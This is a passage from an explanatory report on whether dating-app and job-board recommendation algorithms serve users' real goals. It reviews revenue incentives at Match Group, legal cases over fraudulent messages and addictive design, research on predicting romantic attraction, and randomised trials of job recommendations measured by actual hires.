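When the platform showed men to women, the two aims nearly coincided, because popular men were only 19% choosier than other men. Popular women were 70% choosier than other women, so choosing which women to show by predicted matches produced 38% more matches from 19% fewer messages. Across both directions, the lists chosen for matches produced 25% more matches but would have cost the platform between 3% and 17% of its revenue, depending on how much it charges for opening a profile compared with sending a message.

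The study compares its results with random lists, which it treats as "unbiased", and concludes that some bias towards popular users raises both revenue and matches. The simulation is weak evidence for this because random lists also ignore all the platform's information about who is likely to reply to whom. A fairer comparison would rank users by predicted matches while keeping popular users' share of recommendations equal to their share of the membership.

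Nobody leaves after a match in this version, so it doesn't address the lost-customer argument. A two-period extension addresses it by having users who match in the first period leave and new users join in proportion to the number of matches. If each match removes one man and attracts η new ones, the number of men grows only if η is above 1. As η rises, the lists that maximise revenue over both periods become more like those that maximise matches. Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023) concludes that a young platform has reason to build a reputation for matches, while a mature one may focus on revenue.

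The extension treats a match as the end of the search. But the Norwegian students in Grøntvedt and colleagues' survey met about one person for every 57 Tinder matches, so a typical match doesn't lose the company a customer. More matches may therefore be good for business because most of them don't lead to a meeting, and a company whose revenue rises with matches could still lose money when users form relationships.

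### What Tinder's tests cost

Some of Match Group's attempts to improve Tinder have reduced the app's revenue. Tests of changes to the user experience cost it about $5 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or 1.1% of the $455 million it took from users. The company forecast a cost of $10 million for the second quarter, about 2.2% of the roughly $457 million Tinder went on to earn. It had earlier forecast $14 million for the last quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *Match Group (MTCH) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025).

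These costs are evidence that changes meant to help users can reduce revenue, at least at first. They also show that Match Group will accept a loss. Its chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, told investors in 2025 that it would "prioritize users over short-term revenue and profit". According to the senators' letter, he presented this as a change from how the company had operated.

But the loss is small for a business that keeps 51% of its revenue as profit before interest, tax and some other costs. Match Group also expects to get the money back through better retention and word of mouth. It would have the same reason to invest whether the changes led to more couples or only to longer conversations.

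Later results don't yet show a return. In the second quarter, Match Group's total revenue was $853.1 million (StockStory's *Match Group (NASDAQ:MTCH) Posts Q2 CY2026 Sales In Line With Estimates* (2026)), within the range the company had forecast after allowing for the tests. In the third quarter, total revenue fell 2.5% from a year earlier to $891.2 million and the number of paying users fell 5% (StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026)). Profit rose to $174.4 million (dpa-AFX's *Match Group, Inc. Q3 Profit Climbs* (2026)). But those totals include Hinge and the company's other apps, so the tests' financial effect can't be separated out. To test the lost-customer argument, Match Group would have to report how revenue responded to a change known to produce more couples.

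### The case over fraudulent messages

The most detailed accusation that a dating company knowingly profited from its users' disappointment concerns Match.com, one of Match Group's older websites. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued the company in September 2019. People could join Match.com for free but had to subscribe to read their messages. The site emailed them to say that they had caught someone's eye.

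The FTC alleged that millions of the contacts behind these notices came from accounts Match had already flagged as probably fraudulent. It also alleged that Match stopped suspected accounts from e-mailing existing subscribers. According to the senators' letter, the FTC alleged that nearly 500,000 people subscribed within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement for a fraudulent message. Some of them might have subscribed that day anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many subscriptions the notices caused.

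A poor measure could lead a platform to promote fraudsters by accident. The letter cites a 2012 study by Luiz Pizzato, whose team built the RECON system, and his colleagues. They found that some two-sided recommenders favoured fraudsters because fraudsters reply positively to everyone. The FTC's allegation against Match is different, because if Match blocked messages it suspected of fraud from reaching subscribers while advertising them to everyone else, it had a better measure and chose to ignore it where a sale was at stake.

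No court has decided whether this happened. When the FTC sued, a Match spokesperson said the agency had misrepresented internal e-mails and "relied on cherry-picked data", as MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com* reports. Match Group also said it had permanently ended the disputed practices. In court, it relied on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The FTC answered that it was challenging Match's own advertisements. On 24 March 2022 Judge Ed Kinkeade permanently dismissed the two claims about fraudulent messages before trial, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. He ruled that Match was immune because the automatically generated notices were not its own content, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* explains.

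In August 2025 Match Group agreed to pay $14 million to settle the rest of the case, without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) requires the company to explain the terms of a "six-month guarantee", offer a simple way to cancel, and stop denying paid services to customers who dispute a charge. The order applies to Match.com, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish and several smaller services, but not to Tinder or Hinge.

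The guarantee is relevant to the lost-customer argument because it offered six more months free to subscribers who had not met anyone in the first six. If the company kept this promise, it earned nothing from those subscribers in the second six months. But to qualify, they had to post an approved photograph within a week, write to five different subscribers every month and claim the free period in the last week of the first six months. If they missed any of these conditions, the company could still earn money from their failure to meet someone.

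### The suit over addictive design

In *Oksayan v. Match Group*, a proposed class action filed on 14 February 2024, a group of users made the broader accusation that Match Group had deliberately designed the dating apps Tinder, Hinge and The League to be addictive. *Tinder, Hinge Lawsuit Claims Dating Apps Are Intentionally Designed to Be Addictive* summarises their claim that the apps trap people in a "perpetual pay-to-play loop" that puts profit ahead of their relationship goals.

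Match Group called the claims "preposterous", according to Top Class Actions, saying that countless users had deleted the apps after starting relationships through them. Such cases would show that the apps work for some users, but they don't refute the claim that the apps keep others longer than necessary.

The court never reached that question. The apps' terms of service require users to take disputes to arbitration, and in late 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco paused the case and ruled that the users must arbitrate their claims individually (Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024)). The case has since ended (MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025)). Arbitration is usually private. A public trial might have brought out internal documents showing whether Match Group ever found a feature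 that produced more couples, and what it did with that feature.

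## Do dating platforms' algorithms help people form lasting relationships?

Match Group responded to the lawsuit over addictive design by citing couples who met through its apps. That they met there doesn't show that the apps' rankings helped, because they might also have met, or found equally suitable partners, on an app that showed profiles in random order.

A dating platform gives people access to strangers they would otherwise never meet, and selects which of them each person sees. *Online Dating* (Finkel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2012), a long review of the psychological evidence, assesses access and selection separately, because a platform can be very useful for access even if its selection is no better than chance.

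### How many couples meet online

*Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) used national surveys that asked American adults how they had met their partners. The share of heterosexual couples who met online rose from zero among those who met before 1995 to about 22% in 2009 and 39% in 2017. Around 2013 the internet overtook friends as the most common way to meet. More couples reported meeting in bars and restaurants after 2010, but that increase came entirely from couples who had first met online and then met there in person.

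The most recent figures on how many couples meet online come from Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*. They surveyed 10,482 people in 50 countries, of whom 6,646 had a partner. Among relationships that began in 2010 or later, 21% had started online, ranging from 8% in Ghana to 48% in Poland. Among those that began in 2023, the share was 29% across all the countries and 50% in the United States. The American figure must be based on very few people, since the survey had only about 200 participants per country and few would have started a relationship that year. The team recruited everyone through online panels, which exclude people without internet access and so probably make the shares too high.

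These shares don't show how many couples exist because of the internet. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that meeting online had largely displaced meeting through friends and family. If Daniel would otherwise have met a partner at a friend's party, the app only changed whom he met.

Same-sex couples provide the clearest sign that access matters, since about 65% of them met online in 2017. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a large pool is most valuable to people whose potential partners are hard to find. A gay man in a small town may know hardly any single gay men, while a straight man there probably knows several single women. Researchers could measure the benefit directly by comparing places that got fast internet at different times. This is feasible in the United States, where home use of fast internet grew from 5% to 74% between 2000 and 2009, according to *Internet access and partnership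 formation in the United States*.

### Are couples who met online happier?

In 2013 the psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues published a study of 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. Those who had met online were less likely to have broken up and were more satisfied with their marriages. The dating site eHarmony paid for the study, though Scientific American's *Meeting Your Spouse Online May Lead to A Better Marriage* reports that Cacioppo insisted on safeguards. He called the effects "quite small" in a statement quoted in Medical Xpress' *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages, study finds* (2013).

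Later studies have mostly found no difference or a small one in the other direction. One is the Swiss study *The demography of swiping right* (Potarca, 2020), whose results Kowal and colleagues summarise.

| Study | People | Those who met online, compared with those who met offline |
|---|---|---|
| Cacioppo and colleagues | 19,131 Americans who married between 2005 and 2012 | Slightly more satisfied, slightly fewer break-ups |
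| Rosenfeld and colleagues | National samples of American adults | No difference in relationship quality or break-ups |
| Potarca | 3,245 people in Switzerland | No significant difference in satisfaction |
| Kowal and colleagues | People in 50 countries whose relationships began in 2010 or later | Slightly less satisfied (4.20 against 4.28 out of 5) |

Kowal and colleagues appear to be mistaken in reporting their gap in satisfaction as 0.43 standard deviations, which would be close to a medium-sized effect. A gap of 0.08 points would equal 0.43 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were about 0.19 points, and answers on a five-point scale almost always vary much more than that. Their regression gives a gap of 0.09, which is small whether the unit is points or standard deviations.

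They suggest that results have become less favourable because swiping apps have replaced older websites, where people wrote long profiles and mostly wanted a serious relationship. That may partly explain the change, but Potarca's main analysis covered couples who met between 2008 and 2018, when apps were already spreading, and found no difference.

These comparisons can't show whether meeting online makes a relationship better or worse, because people who meet online differ from those who don't. Suppose people who want to settle down are 0.4 points more satisfied than others, wherever they met their partner. If they make up 60% of those who met offline and 40% of those who met online, the online group will score 0.08 points lower on average, even though meeting online had no effect. Kowal and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, social status and relationship length, but not for personality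 or what people were looking for. Finkel and colleagues describe a bias in the opposite direction for eHarmony, whose members had to be keen enough to pay and stable enough to pass its screening.

The offline couples in Cacioppo's study illustrate the problem. Those who had met at school or at a place of worship were more satisfied than those who had met at work or in a bar. This is more likely because churchgoers differ from people who look for a partner in a bar than because churches are good at matching their members.

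Even a true effect of meeting online would be weak evidence about ranking. The surveys include people who met on social networks as well as those who met on dating apps, and they leave out everyone who used an app for years without finding a partner.

### Predicting attraction from questionnaires

Selecting matches can be useful only if something known about two strangers indicates how they will get on. For *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested this with 350 American students who attended speed-dating events in 2005 and 2007. A week or two beforehand, each student filled in a 30-minute questionnaire on personality, values, well-being, their own attractiveness and what they wanted in a partner. At the event, each student had four-minute dates with about 12 people of the opposite sex and rated their attraction to each on a nine-point scale.

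The researchers then separated general tendencies from attraction to a particular person. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5. Daniel gives his dates 6 on average, so he is one point easier to please than average. Ruth receives 5.5 on average, so she is half a point more popular than average. We would therefore expect Daniel to give Ruth 6.5. If he gives her 8, the extra 1.5 points are specific to the pair, which is the part a matchmaking service claims to find.

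Joel and colleagues used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages thousands of decision trees and can detect combinations of traits that researchers did not specify in advance. For example, it could detect a pattern if outgoing women appealed mainly to men with low self-esteem.

| Source of attraction | Share of all variation in ratings | How much of it the questionnaires predicted |
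|---|---|---|
| How much the rater likes people in general | 12–14% | 5–18% |
| How much people in general like the person rated | 23–26% | 18–27% |
| Attraction specific to the pair | 31–36% | −5% to 1% |

The remaining 27% to 32% of the variation was measurement error. A negative figure in the last column means the model did worse than predicting the same average for every pair. When the researchers trained models on the 2005 events and applied them to the 2007 events, the predictions of who would be choosy and who would be popular correlated modestly with the actual results (0.19 and 0.26). For attraction specific to a pair, the correlations were −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

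Multiplying the two columns shows that the questionnaires accounted for only roughly 7% of all the variation in attraction, and nearly all of that was general popularity and choosiness. A ranking based only on this information would put the women in the same order for every man, which is why Clara ends up on everyone's list.

The method does not seem to be at fault. Random forests found effects specific to a pair in artificial data where the researchers had planted them. They also explained 16% to 29% of the attraction specific to a pair when the researchers added the students' impressions of each date, especially whether they had felt chemistry. But students recorded those impressions at the same time as their attraction, so the two partly measure the same thing.

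The students were also unusually alike, nearly all about 19 or 20. A more varied group would have included many pairs with an obvious mismatch, such as a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old, and Joel and colleagues expect that age, religion or social background would predict some attraction in such a group. Dating apps already let people filter by age and distance, so the study is most relevant to the choice people make after filtering. It is also only indirect evidence about lasting relationships. No study that Joel and colleagues knew of had measured people before they met and then followed them as a couple. They suspect that long-term compatibility would be even harder to predict.

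### Behaviour, simulated dates and language models

Apps record what people do, which gives them data the speed-dating study lacked. Finkel and colleagues note that by 2010 eHarmony was collecting about 600 pieces of data on each user, including how often they logged in and what the people they contacted had in common. Such records can show that a man who says he prefers liberal brunettes mostly clicks on conservative blondes.

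A record of clicks may be a poor guide to how two people will get on in person. The dating site OkCupid once ran an app that arranged blind dates. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014), Rudder, the site's co-founder, reports that women enjoyed these dates about equally whatever the man looked like, with very similar results for men. On the ordinary site, the same women judged men by their looks as much as everyone else did, so there is no sign that they agreed to blind dates because they cared less about looks. A model trained on their clicks would have learned a strong preference for looks that made little difference to how much they enjoyed a date.

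Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development*, gathered richer data over a longer period. For seven months, 208 single people reported their changing interest in 1,065 potential partners. These reports cover the stage between a first impression and a relationship, which the speed-dating study could not observe. But a matchmaking service would not have such reports before introducing two people, because people can describe their feelings about someone only once they are aware of that person.

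Researchers have begun using language models to simulate the meeting instead. In *Love First, Know Later* (2025), a language model uses descriptions of two people to write both sides of a speed date, including private thoughts that the other side doesn't receive. In response to a second prompt, a model then scores the pair's compatibility from 0 to 10, based on the public part of the conversation and ten examples of real outcomes, five matches and five non-matches. *Enhancing Impression Change Prediction in Speed Dating Simulations Based on Speakers' Personalities* (2025) predicts how speakers' impressions of each other change during a simulated date.

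A simulated date adds no new facts about Daniel and Ruth, because the model writes it from their profiles. It could still help if language models have learned from vast amounts of text how people with certain traits tend to get on, which a random forest trained on 163 students could not. But the model's scoring prompt in *Love First, Know Later* includes theories for it to consider, such as that similar people attract, and similarity has predicted little in real meetings. A convincing test would have to remove the effects of each person's general popularity and choosiness, as Joel and colleagues did. Otherwise a model could score well just by recognising attractive people.

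### When OkCupid told users the wrong score

A score can also appear to work because people believe it. OkCupid's match percentage correlated with successful messages, longer conversations and exchanges of contact details. Rudder wondered whether it worked only because the site told people that it did. The company therefore told pairs with a true score of 30% that their score was 90%, and told some pairs with a true score of 90% that it was 30%. It gave them the correct scores afterwards.

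People sent more first messages when they saw a high score. OkCupid then measured how often a first message led to a real conversation, which it defined as four messages. According to Refinery29 (2014), this happened 17% of the time for poor matches who were told they were good, and 16% of the time for good matches who were told they were poor.

Judging by those two rates, a false high score had about as much effect as real compatibility. Compared with poor matches who were told the truth, a false high score raised the conversation rate to 17%, and real compatibility without a high score raised it to 16%. Rudder did not report how many people took part, so the one-point difference could be chance. The display's influence may also be larger than it looks, because a high score persuades less interested people to write, and their messages are probably less likely to start a conversation.

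Pairs who were good matches and knew it did best, and Rudder concluded that OkCupid "definitely works". He saw a similar pattern in exchanges of contact details, though those data were noisier. The results suggest that the score contained some real information. But a shared interest mentioned in both profiles can be enough to start a four-message conversation, whereas Joel and colleagues measured attraction in person. Rudder's test did not track dates or relationships, so it can't show whether the influence of a false score lasts beyond the first meeting.

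Dating companies have trouble using messages to check their own algorithms, because the algorithms' recommendations influence who writes to whom. If an app tells Daniel that Ruth is "Most Compatible" with him and he then writes to her, his message is partly a response to the label. A model trained on such messages will appear to predict compatibility better than it does.

### Claims of scientific matching

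Finkel and colleagues had warned of this placebo effect two years earlier, when they criticised companies that advertised scientific matching. eHarmony asked new members around 300 questions, grouped the answers into 29 dimensions and matched people mainly by similarity. It claimed that 542 of its members married every day in the United States. Even if that figure was right, it did not show how many would have married without eHarmony, or with partners eHarmony had picked at random.

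The review's main objection was to the principle of matching people by similarity. In three national samples from Australia, Britain and Germany, totalling 23,250 people, a person's own personality accounted for about 6% of the variation in their relationship satisfaction, and their partner's personality for another 1% to 3%. Similarity between the partners' personalities added 0.5%. A separate analysis of 313 studies found that similarity predicted attraction between strangers in laboratories but had no significant effect on satisfaction in existing relationships. Similarity in values may matter more than similarity in personality, but the findings on this conflict.

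Finkel and colleagues also argued that much of what decides a relationship's future happens after the couple meet. A questionnaire completed beforehand cannot record how they will handle an argument, a redundancy or a sick child.

Companies and researchers can nonetheless report high accuracy. If 7% of couples divorce each year, a forecast that nobody will divorce is right 93% of the time but identifies none of the couples who do. Similarly, the Norwegian students had one meeting for every 57 matches, so a model that predicted no match would lead to a meeting would be right about 98% of the time. Formulas also tend to fail on new people. In one analysis the review cites, a formula's success at identifying people who had divorced fell from 65% to 21% when the researchers applied it to the half of their sample they had not used to build it.

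Britain's Advertising Standards Authority ruled that eHarmony's phrase "scientifically proven matching system" was misleading because the company's evidence did not show that users had a significantly greater chance of finding lasting love than people who didn't use the service. eHarmony said it "respectfully disagrees", according to BBC News' *Dating website eHarmony's 'scientific' match ad banned*, and had argued that its system could offer an advantage over meeting people by chance. These are different comparisons, since an algorithm could choose matches better than chance while its users still do no better than people who find partners through friends, work or another app.

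Rosenfeld and colleagues are more hopeful about the technology. They accept reasons to doubt the companies' scientific claims, but point out that a platform can use data and experiments to improve its algorithm, while a network of friends has no comparable way to get better at matchmaking.

A randomised trial could settle much of this. Finkel and colleagues proposed one with four groups, followed over time:

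| Group | What members are told | Whom they meet through the service |
|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | A scientific system has chosen their matches | People the algorithm has paired with them |
| Placebo | The same | People chosen at random, within limits such as age |
| General suitability only | The same | People the algorithm rates as good partners in general |
| Waiting list | They can join when the trial ends | Nobody, until then |

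The waiting list would measure the benefit of the whole service, including access. The placebo group would show how much of the benefit came from belief in the algorithm. The third group matters most for claims about compatibility, because a service can improve its members' results just by turning away people likely to make poor partners, as eHarmony did with some applicants.

In 2012 Finkel and colleagues found no randomised experiment testing whether any dating site or its matching worked. The live tests on CoupLink, SweetRing and the American app described earlier tracked outcomes only as far as matches or messages, so they do not show whether the algorithms help people form lasting relationships.

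### How much a better target could change

Even if Tinder replaced Sparks with lasting relationships as its target, and had a complete record of them, its model would still have to predict whether Daniel and Ruth would be happy together before they met. If nothing in the data distinguishes Ruth from other women who would make equally good partners for most men, the new target can't help the app pick her for Daniel.

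The speed-dating results give a rough idea of the size of this limit. When Joel and colleagues tested the questionnaires on new people, the answers explained less than 0.1% of attraction specific to a pair, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.03. In the earlier example, the highest of 1,000 scores was about 3.24 standard deviations above average. Multiplying that by the correlation gives an expected attraction, for the pair with that score, of at most about 0.1 standard deviations above average.

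| How Daniel's partner is chosen | His expected attraction specific to her, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| The highest of 1,000 questionnaire scores | At most 0.10 |
| Daniel meets 12 women at random and picks the one he is most drawn to | 1.63 |
| The best of 1,000 women, with perfect prediction | 3.24 |

On these figures, going on a dozen random dates would help Daniel far more than choosing the woman with the best questionnaire score out of 1,000, though the dates would take a dozen evenings and the woman he liked would have to like him too. This is a good argument for the value of access to potential partners. A platform that only introduced people who lived nearby and wanted the same kind of relationship could be doing most of what a platform can do.

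However, a better target would still change the parts of the ranking that don't depend on chemistry. A model can learn to predict who replies, who turns up to dates and who wants a relationship. Trained on relationships instead of likes, it would probably rank people lower if they like everyone back but never meet anyone. It might also give less weight to looks, if OkCupid's blind dates are typical. These changes could save Daniel a lot of wasted evenings, even if they didn't help him find the woman who suited him best.

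A model that learned that calm, reliable people make good partners would recommend the same ones to everyone, and the resulting congestion would reduce these gains. Finding women who suit Daniel in particular would avoid that, but it requires the kind of prediction that failed in the speed-dating study.

That failure may not be permanent. Joel and colleagues suggest that attraction may depend on many tiny interactions between two people's traits, which researchers could detect only with many thousands of participants. A large app has that many users, though it would need to ask them about their dates. If its model explained even 1% of the attraction specific to a pair, the woman it ranked first out of 1,000 would be about 0.32 standard deviations above average for Daniel. That would be at least three times what the questionnaires achieved, but a fifth of what he could expect from the 12 random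 dates.

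## Do job recommendations lead to hires or only to clicks and applications?

None of the live dating trials described so far recorded whether users formed relationships, but several trials of job recommendations have measured whether people found work. Public employment services run large job boards, and their governments keep records of who works where. Sweden has a monthly register of each person's earnings from each employer, and French employers must by law report the people they hire. Researchers can link these records to the recommendations each person received. The records include people who stop using the site, so researchers can distinguish those who found a job from those who gave up, which Tinder can't do for relationships. Public employment services also don't lose subscription revenue when their users find jobs.

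A job in a register is still a proxy for a suitable job, but it is much closer to the goal than an application.

### A Swedish job board

Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching*, tested recommendations on Platsbanken, the Swedish employment service's job board, which carries almost all of the country's vacancies. Their system learned only from clicks. It suggested vacancies that had attracted people with similar clicking histories, leaving out roughly the most popular 15%. The service could not have targeted hires, because data protection law allowed researchers to link clicks to employment records but did not allow the site to use those records in its daily recommendations.

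The trial ran from April 2021 to March 2022. A random half of 1.9 million users saw their recommendations. The system also made lists for the other half without showing them, so the researchers could measure how often people found the same kinds of jobs by themselves. They also randomised 605,000 vacancies, half of which never appeared as recommendations. They had employment records for about 246,000 of the users.

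| Outcome | Change for users assigned to see recommendations |
|---|---|
| Clicks on recommended jobs | +44% |
| Applications to recommended jobs | +31% |
| Clicks on all jobs | +0.4% |
| Applications to all jobs | −0.8%, not significant |
| Had any earnings afterwards | +0.7% |
| Average monthly earnings | +0.9%, not significant |

The large increases at the top barely raise the totals, because the recommended jobs would have received only about 3% of clicks without the recommendations, and most of the extra clicks on them replaced clicks on other jobs.

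Employment rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 60.6%. This gain is only just statistically significant, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. The share of months in which people worked rose by 0.3 points, or about one more day of work a year. Another abstract of the study, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching*, gives the relative gain in employment as 0.6% instead of 0.7%.

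The researchers also examined 59 million pairs of a job seeker and a recommended vacancy. Showing someone a vacancy raised the chance that they applied by 31% and the chance that they ended up working for that employer by 11%. The extra applications led to a job only about a third as often as the applications people would have sent anyway. Applying the usual success rate to the extra applications would have overestimated the extra hires by a factor of about three.

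Some of that 11% gain replaced hires into other jobs on the same person's list. After allowing for this, people got about 2% more jobs from their lists. Averaged over the 400,000 people in this part of the analysis, the gain is about 0.14 percentage points. The calculation counts only jobs that people applied for through the site, but it suggests that the main estimate of 0.4 points may be too high.

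Even so, a ranking that targeted clicks seems to have helped slightly with employment, perhaps partly because clicks were a reasonable guide to interest. Among users who were not shown their recommendations, 14.6% of clicks on recommended jobs led to an application the same day, compared with 12.7% of clicks on other jobs.

### French trials with little or no effect

Choosing recommendations by predicted employment does not guarantee a larger gain. For *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (2024), Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues worked with La Bonne Boîte, a French public site that predicts which firms will hire, whether or not they have advertised a vacancy. They chose recommendations to maximise the expected number of people in work, allowing for congestion and for the difficulty of changing occupation. In late 2019 they emailed about 534,000 job seekers links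 to up to eight firms each, and sent no such emails to another 267,000.

Over the next four months, 19% of the comparison group found a job. The emails raised this share by 0.08 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Short-term hires rose by 0.14 points from a base of 15%, and long-term hires fell by a statistically insignificant 0.07 points. The paper's abstract emphasises the increase in short-term hires, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because it is significant only at the 10% level and is the most favourable of the three results.

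The predictions were good. One in 143 applications to the recommended firms led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 if people had applied indiscriminately to firms on the site. But the emails barely changed where people applied. A quarter of recipients clicked on a link, and in a survey they reported contacting 7.3% of the firms recommended to them. Behaghel and colleagues estimate that recipients would have contacted 6.2% without the emails. At that rate, eight recommendations would lead to less than a tenth of an extra application per person and raise the chance of a job by about 0.06 percentage points. Even a trial with 800,000 people could not reliably detect an effect that small.

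In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues studied a website that gave users search tips and suggested new occupations and places to look. The trial included 212,277 people in France. Users adopted some of the tips, but according to Behaghel and colleagues, the trial found no effect on employment.

*Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a more recent French trial with 52,465 job seekers, classified by their predicted beliefs about the job market. Some received suggestions of occupations close to the one they wanted. Among people with accurate or favourable beliefs, the suggestions raised applications to posted vacancies by 11%, and applications to the suggested occupations by 21%, without a measurable gain in employment. An agency that tracked only applications could wrongly conclude that it was helping these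 people find work. The result resembles the experiment in which AI-written job posts drew more applications but produced no more hires.

Pessimists, who underestimated their chances, largely ignored the suggested occupations. They still became more likely to find work, apparently because the message prompted them to send more unsolicited applications, but more of their new jobs were fixed-term. An agency that judged the suggestions by applications to the suggested occupations would have concluded that they worked for the first group but not for pessimists.

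Crépon and colleagues also sent some pessimistic job seekers a different message, encouraging them to search harder and aim for better pay in the occupations they already had in mind. It raised the chance of finding work by 2.9 percentage points among those who had been searching little. This gain is for one subgroup, but it is far larger than the average gain in Sweden. A better list of vacancies may do little for people whose main difficulty is that they no longer expect to succeed.

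### Predicted hires or stated preferences

Most of these trials compared giving recommendations with giving none. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) compared recommendations that had different targets, using vacancies from the French employment service.

They began with two rankings of vacancies. The first was by predicted hires, using a neural network trained on people who had found work to score the vacancy each person had filled above the others. The second was by how well vacancies fitted a job seeker's profile and stated criteria. Occupation and skills each had about a third of the weight, and the rest went to distance, pay, hours and similar features. The rankings differed widely. On average, the vacancy ranked first by predicted hires ranked 2,027th by stated criteria, and the one ranked first by stated criteria ranked 4,403rd by predicted hires.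 An application to a typical vacancy on the first list had an estimated 6% chance of success, compared with 2% on the second.

Bied and colleagues use a model of job search to work out what the ranking should maximise. In the model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is the chance that they apply, multiplied by the chance that they get the job if they apply, multiplied by their average gain from a successful application. The researchers infer this gain from the chance of applying, because people are more likely to apply when they have more to gain. If a is the chance of applying and p is the chance of success after applying, the value under the model's assumptions is −p × ln(1 − a), in arbitrary units.

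Suppose Ruth is a pastry chef looking for work, and the site can show her three vacancies.

| Vacancy | Chance that she applies | Chance that she gets it if she applies | Chance of both | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night cleaner | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| Head pastry chef at a grand hotel | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.007 |
| Baker at a local shop | 20% | 8% | 1.6% | 0.018 |

A ranking by her chance of success puts the cleaning job first, although she hardly wants it. A ranking by applications puts the hotel first, although the hotel will almost certainly reject her. The bakery is the most useful suggestion because she would quite like the job and has a fair chance of getting it.

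In this example, ranking jobs by the chance that a person both applies and is hired gives the same order as the full formula. The two differ noticeably only when people are very likely to apply, and in the French experiments people applied to fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw. Ranking by this combined chance should therefore come very close to the model's ideal. A platform sends people to jobs they don't want when it ranks only by the chance that an application would succeed, as if everyone would apply for everything.

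The model assumes that people know their chances and apply when applying is worthwhile. The pessimists in Crépon and colleagues' trial don't fit that assumption. If Ruth wrongly believes that no good bakery would take her, she won't apply to one, and the model will estimate that she has little to gain from the job.

Bied and colleagues tried several ways of combining the two rankings. The simplest in their March 2022 trial, which had 18,947 participants, kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring scores and sorted those by stated criteria. People rated the resulting lists higher than lists based on either ranking alone. They also clicked about 15% more often than people whose lists used only stated criteria, but the trial recorded only three hires.

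In a June 2023 test with 30,973 participants, the team instead used the stated criteria and predicted applications as inputs to the model that predicted hires. People who saw the new system's lists applied about twice as often as those whose lists used only stated criteria. Lists ranked only by predicted applications produced a similar increase. Lists that mixed the new system's ranking with stated criteria led to about three times as many hires as stated criteria alone, but hires were so rare that the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

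Because there were so few hires, the researchers compared the lists mainly by their estimated value under the model. The new system came very close to the best possible ranking on this measure, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the estimate of who would get a job relied mainly on the system's own score, including its errors. The higher application rates are stronger evidence that people prefer lists that combine the two kinds of information. They don't show that the lists get more people into work, and neither experiment had a group without recommendations.

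### Recommending workers to employers

Platforms can also recommend candidates to employers. Horton (2017), in *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations*, reports an experiment on an online labour market for freelancers. Employers who received recommendations filled technical vacancies, such as programming jobs, 20% more often than those who did not. The gain was largest for jobs likely to attract few applicants.

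An earlier draft, *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking* (Horton, 2012), describes the experiment, which began on the oDesk market in June 2011. When new employers posted a job, the site recommended about six workers to a randomly chosen group of them. These were workers who seemed relevant, able and available. The site used signs of availability, such as a recently finished project, which made it less likely to recommend people who were too busy to reply. The recommendations had no effect on non-technical vacancies, such as data entry, which attracted more applicants and probably made them easier to screen.

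Horton found no sign that the recommended workers displaced other applicants for the same jobs. In the draft, employers with technical vacancies also hired more people who had applied without an invitation, apparently because the recommendations led them to examine all their applicants more closely. The extra hires probably did not displace local workers either, since only 15% of employers said they would have hired someone locally without oDesk. Most were choosing between hiring online, doing the work themselves and leaving it undone.

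This effect is much larger than any the job-board trials found for job seekers in general. An employer who has just posted a vacancy intends to hire someone soon, and can invite a recommended worker with a click. A job seeker who follows a recommendation still has to write an application and compete with other applicants.

### What employment records miss

The main Swedish measure counts anyone with earnings in at least one later month, so a few weeks of casual work count as much as a permanent job. Le Barbanchon and colleagues could partly check job quality. Among people who went to work for an employer on their list, recommendations had no detectable effect on wages, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 5% either way. Total time working for those employers rose by about 10%, nearly the same percentage as the number of hires, so the extra jobs seem to have lasted about as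 long as the others. The French results are less reassuring, since the possible gain from Behaghel and colleagues' emails was in short-term contracts.

None of these trials reports asking people, some months into a new job, whether it suited them. Bied and colleagues' participants rated vacancies, but only from the advertisements. Horton's draft reports no detectable difference in the productivity of the matches, but productivity is closer to the employer's goal than to the worker's. A short survey six months after each hire would provide much of this missing information, and it would be easier to run than a survey of couples because the agency would know whom to ask.

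The records also can't directly show who would otherwise have got the job. If a bakery was going to hire someone anyway, recommending the job to Ruth may only change who gets it. Behaghel and colleagues describe a Danish trial by Altmann and colleagues in which information about vacancies substantially helped the people who received it, but when most job seekers in an area received it, it considerably displaced others.

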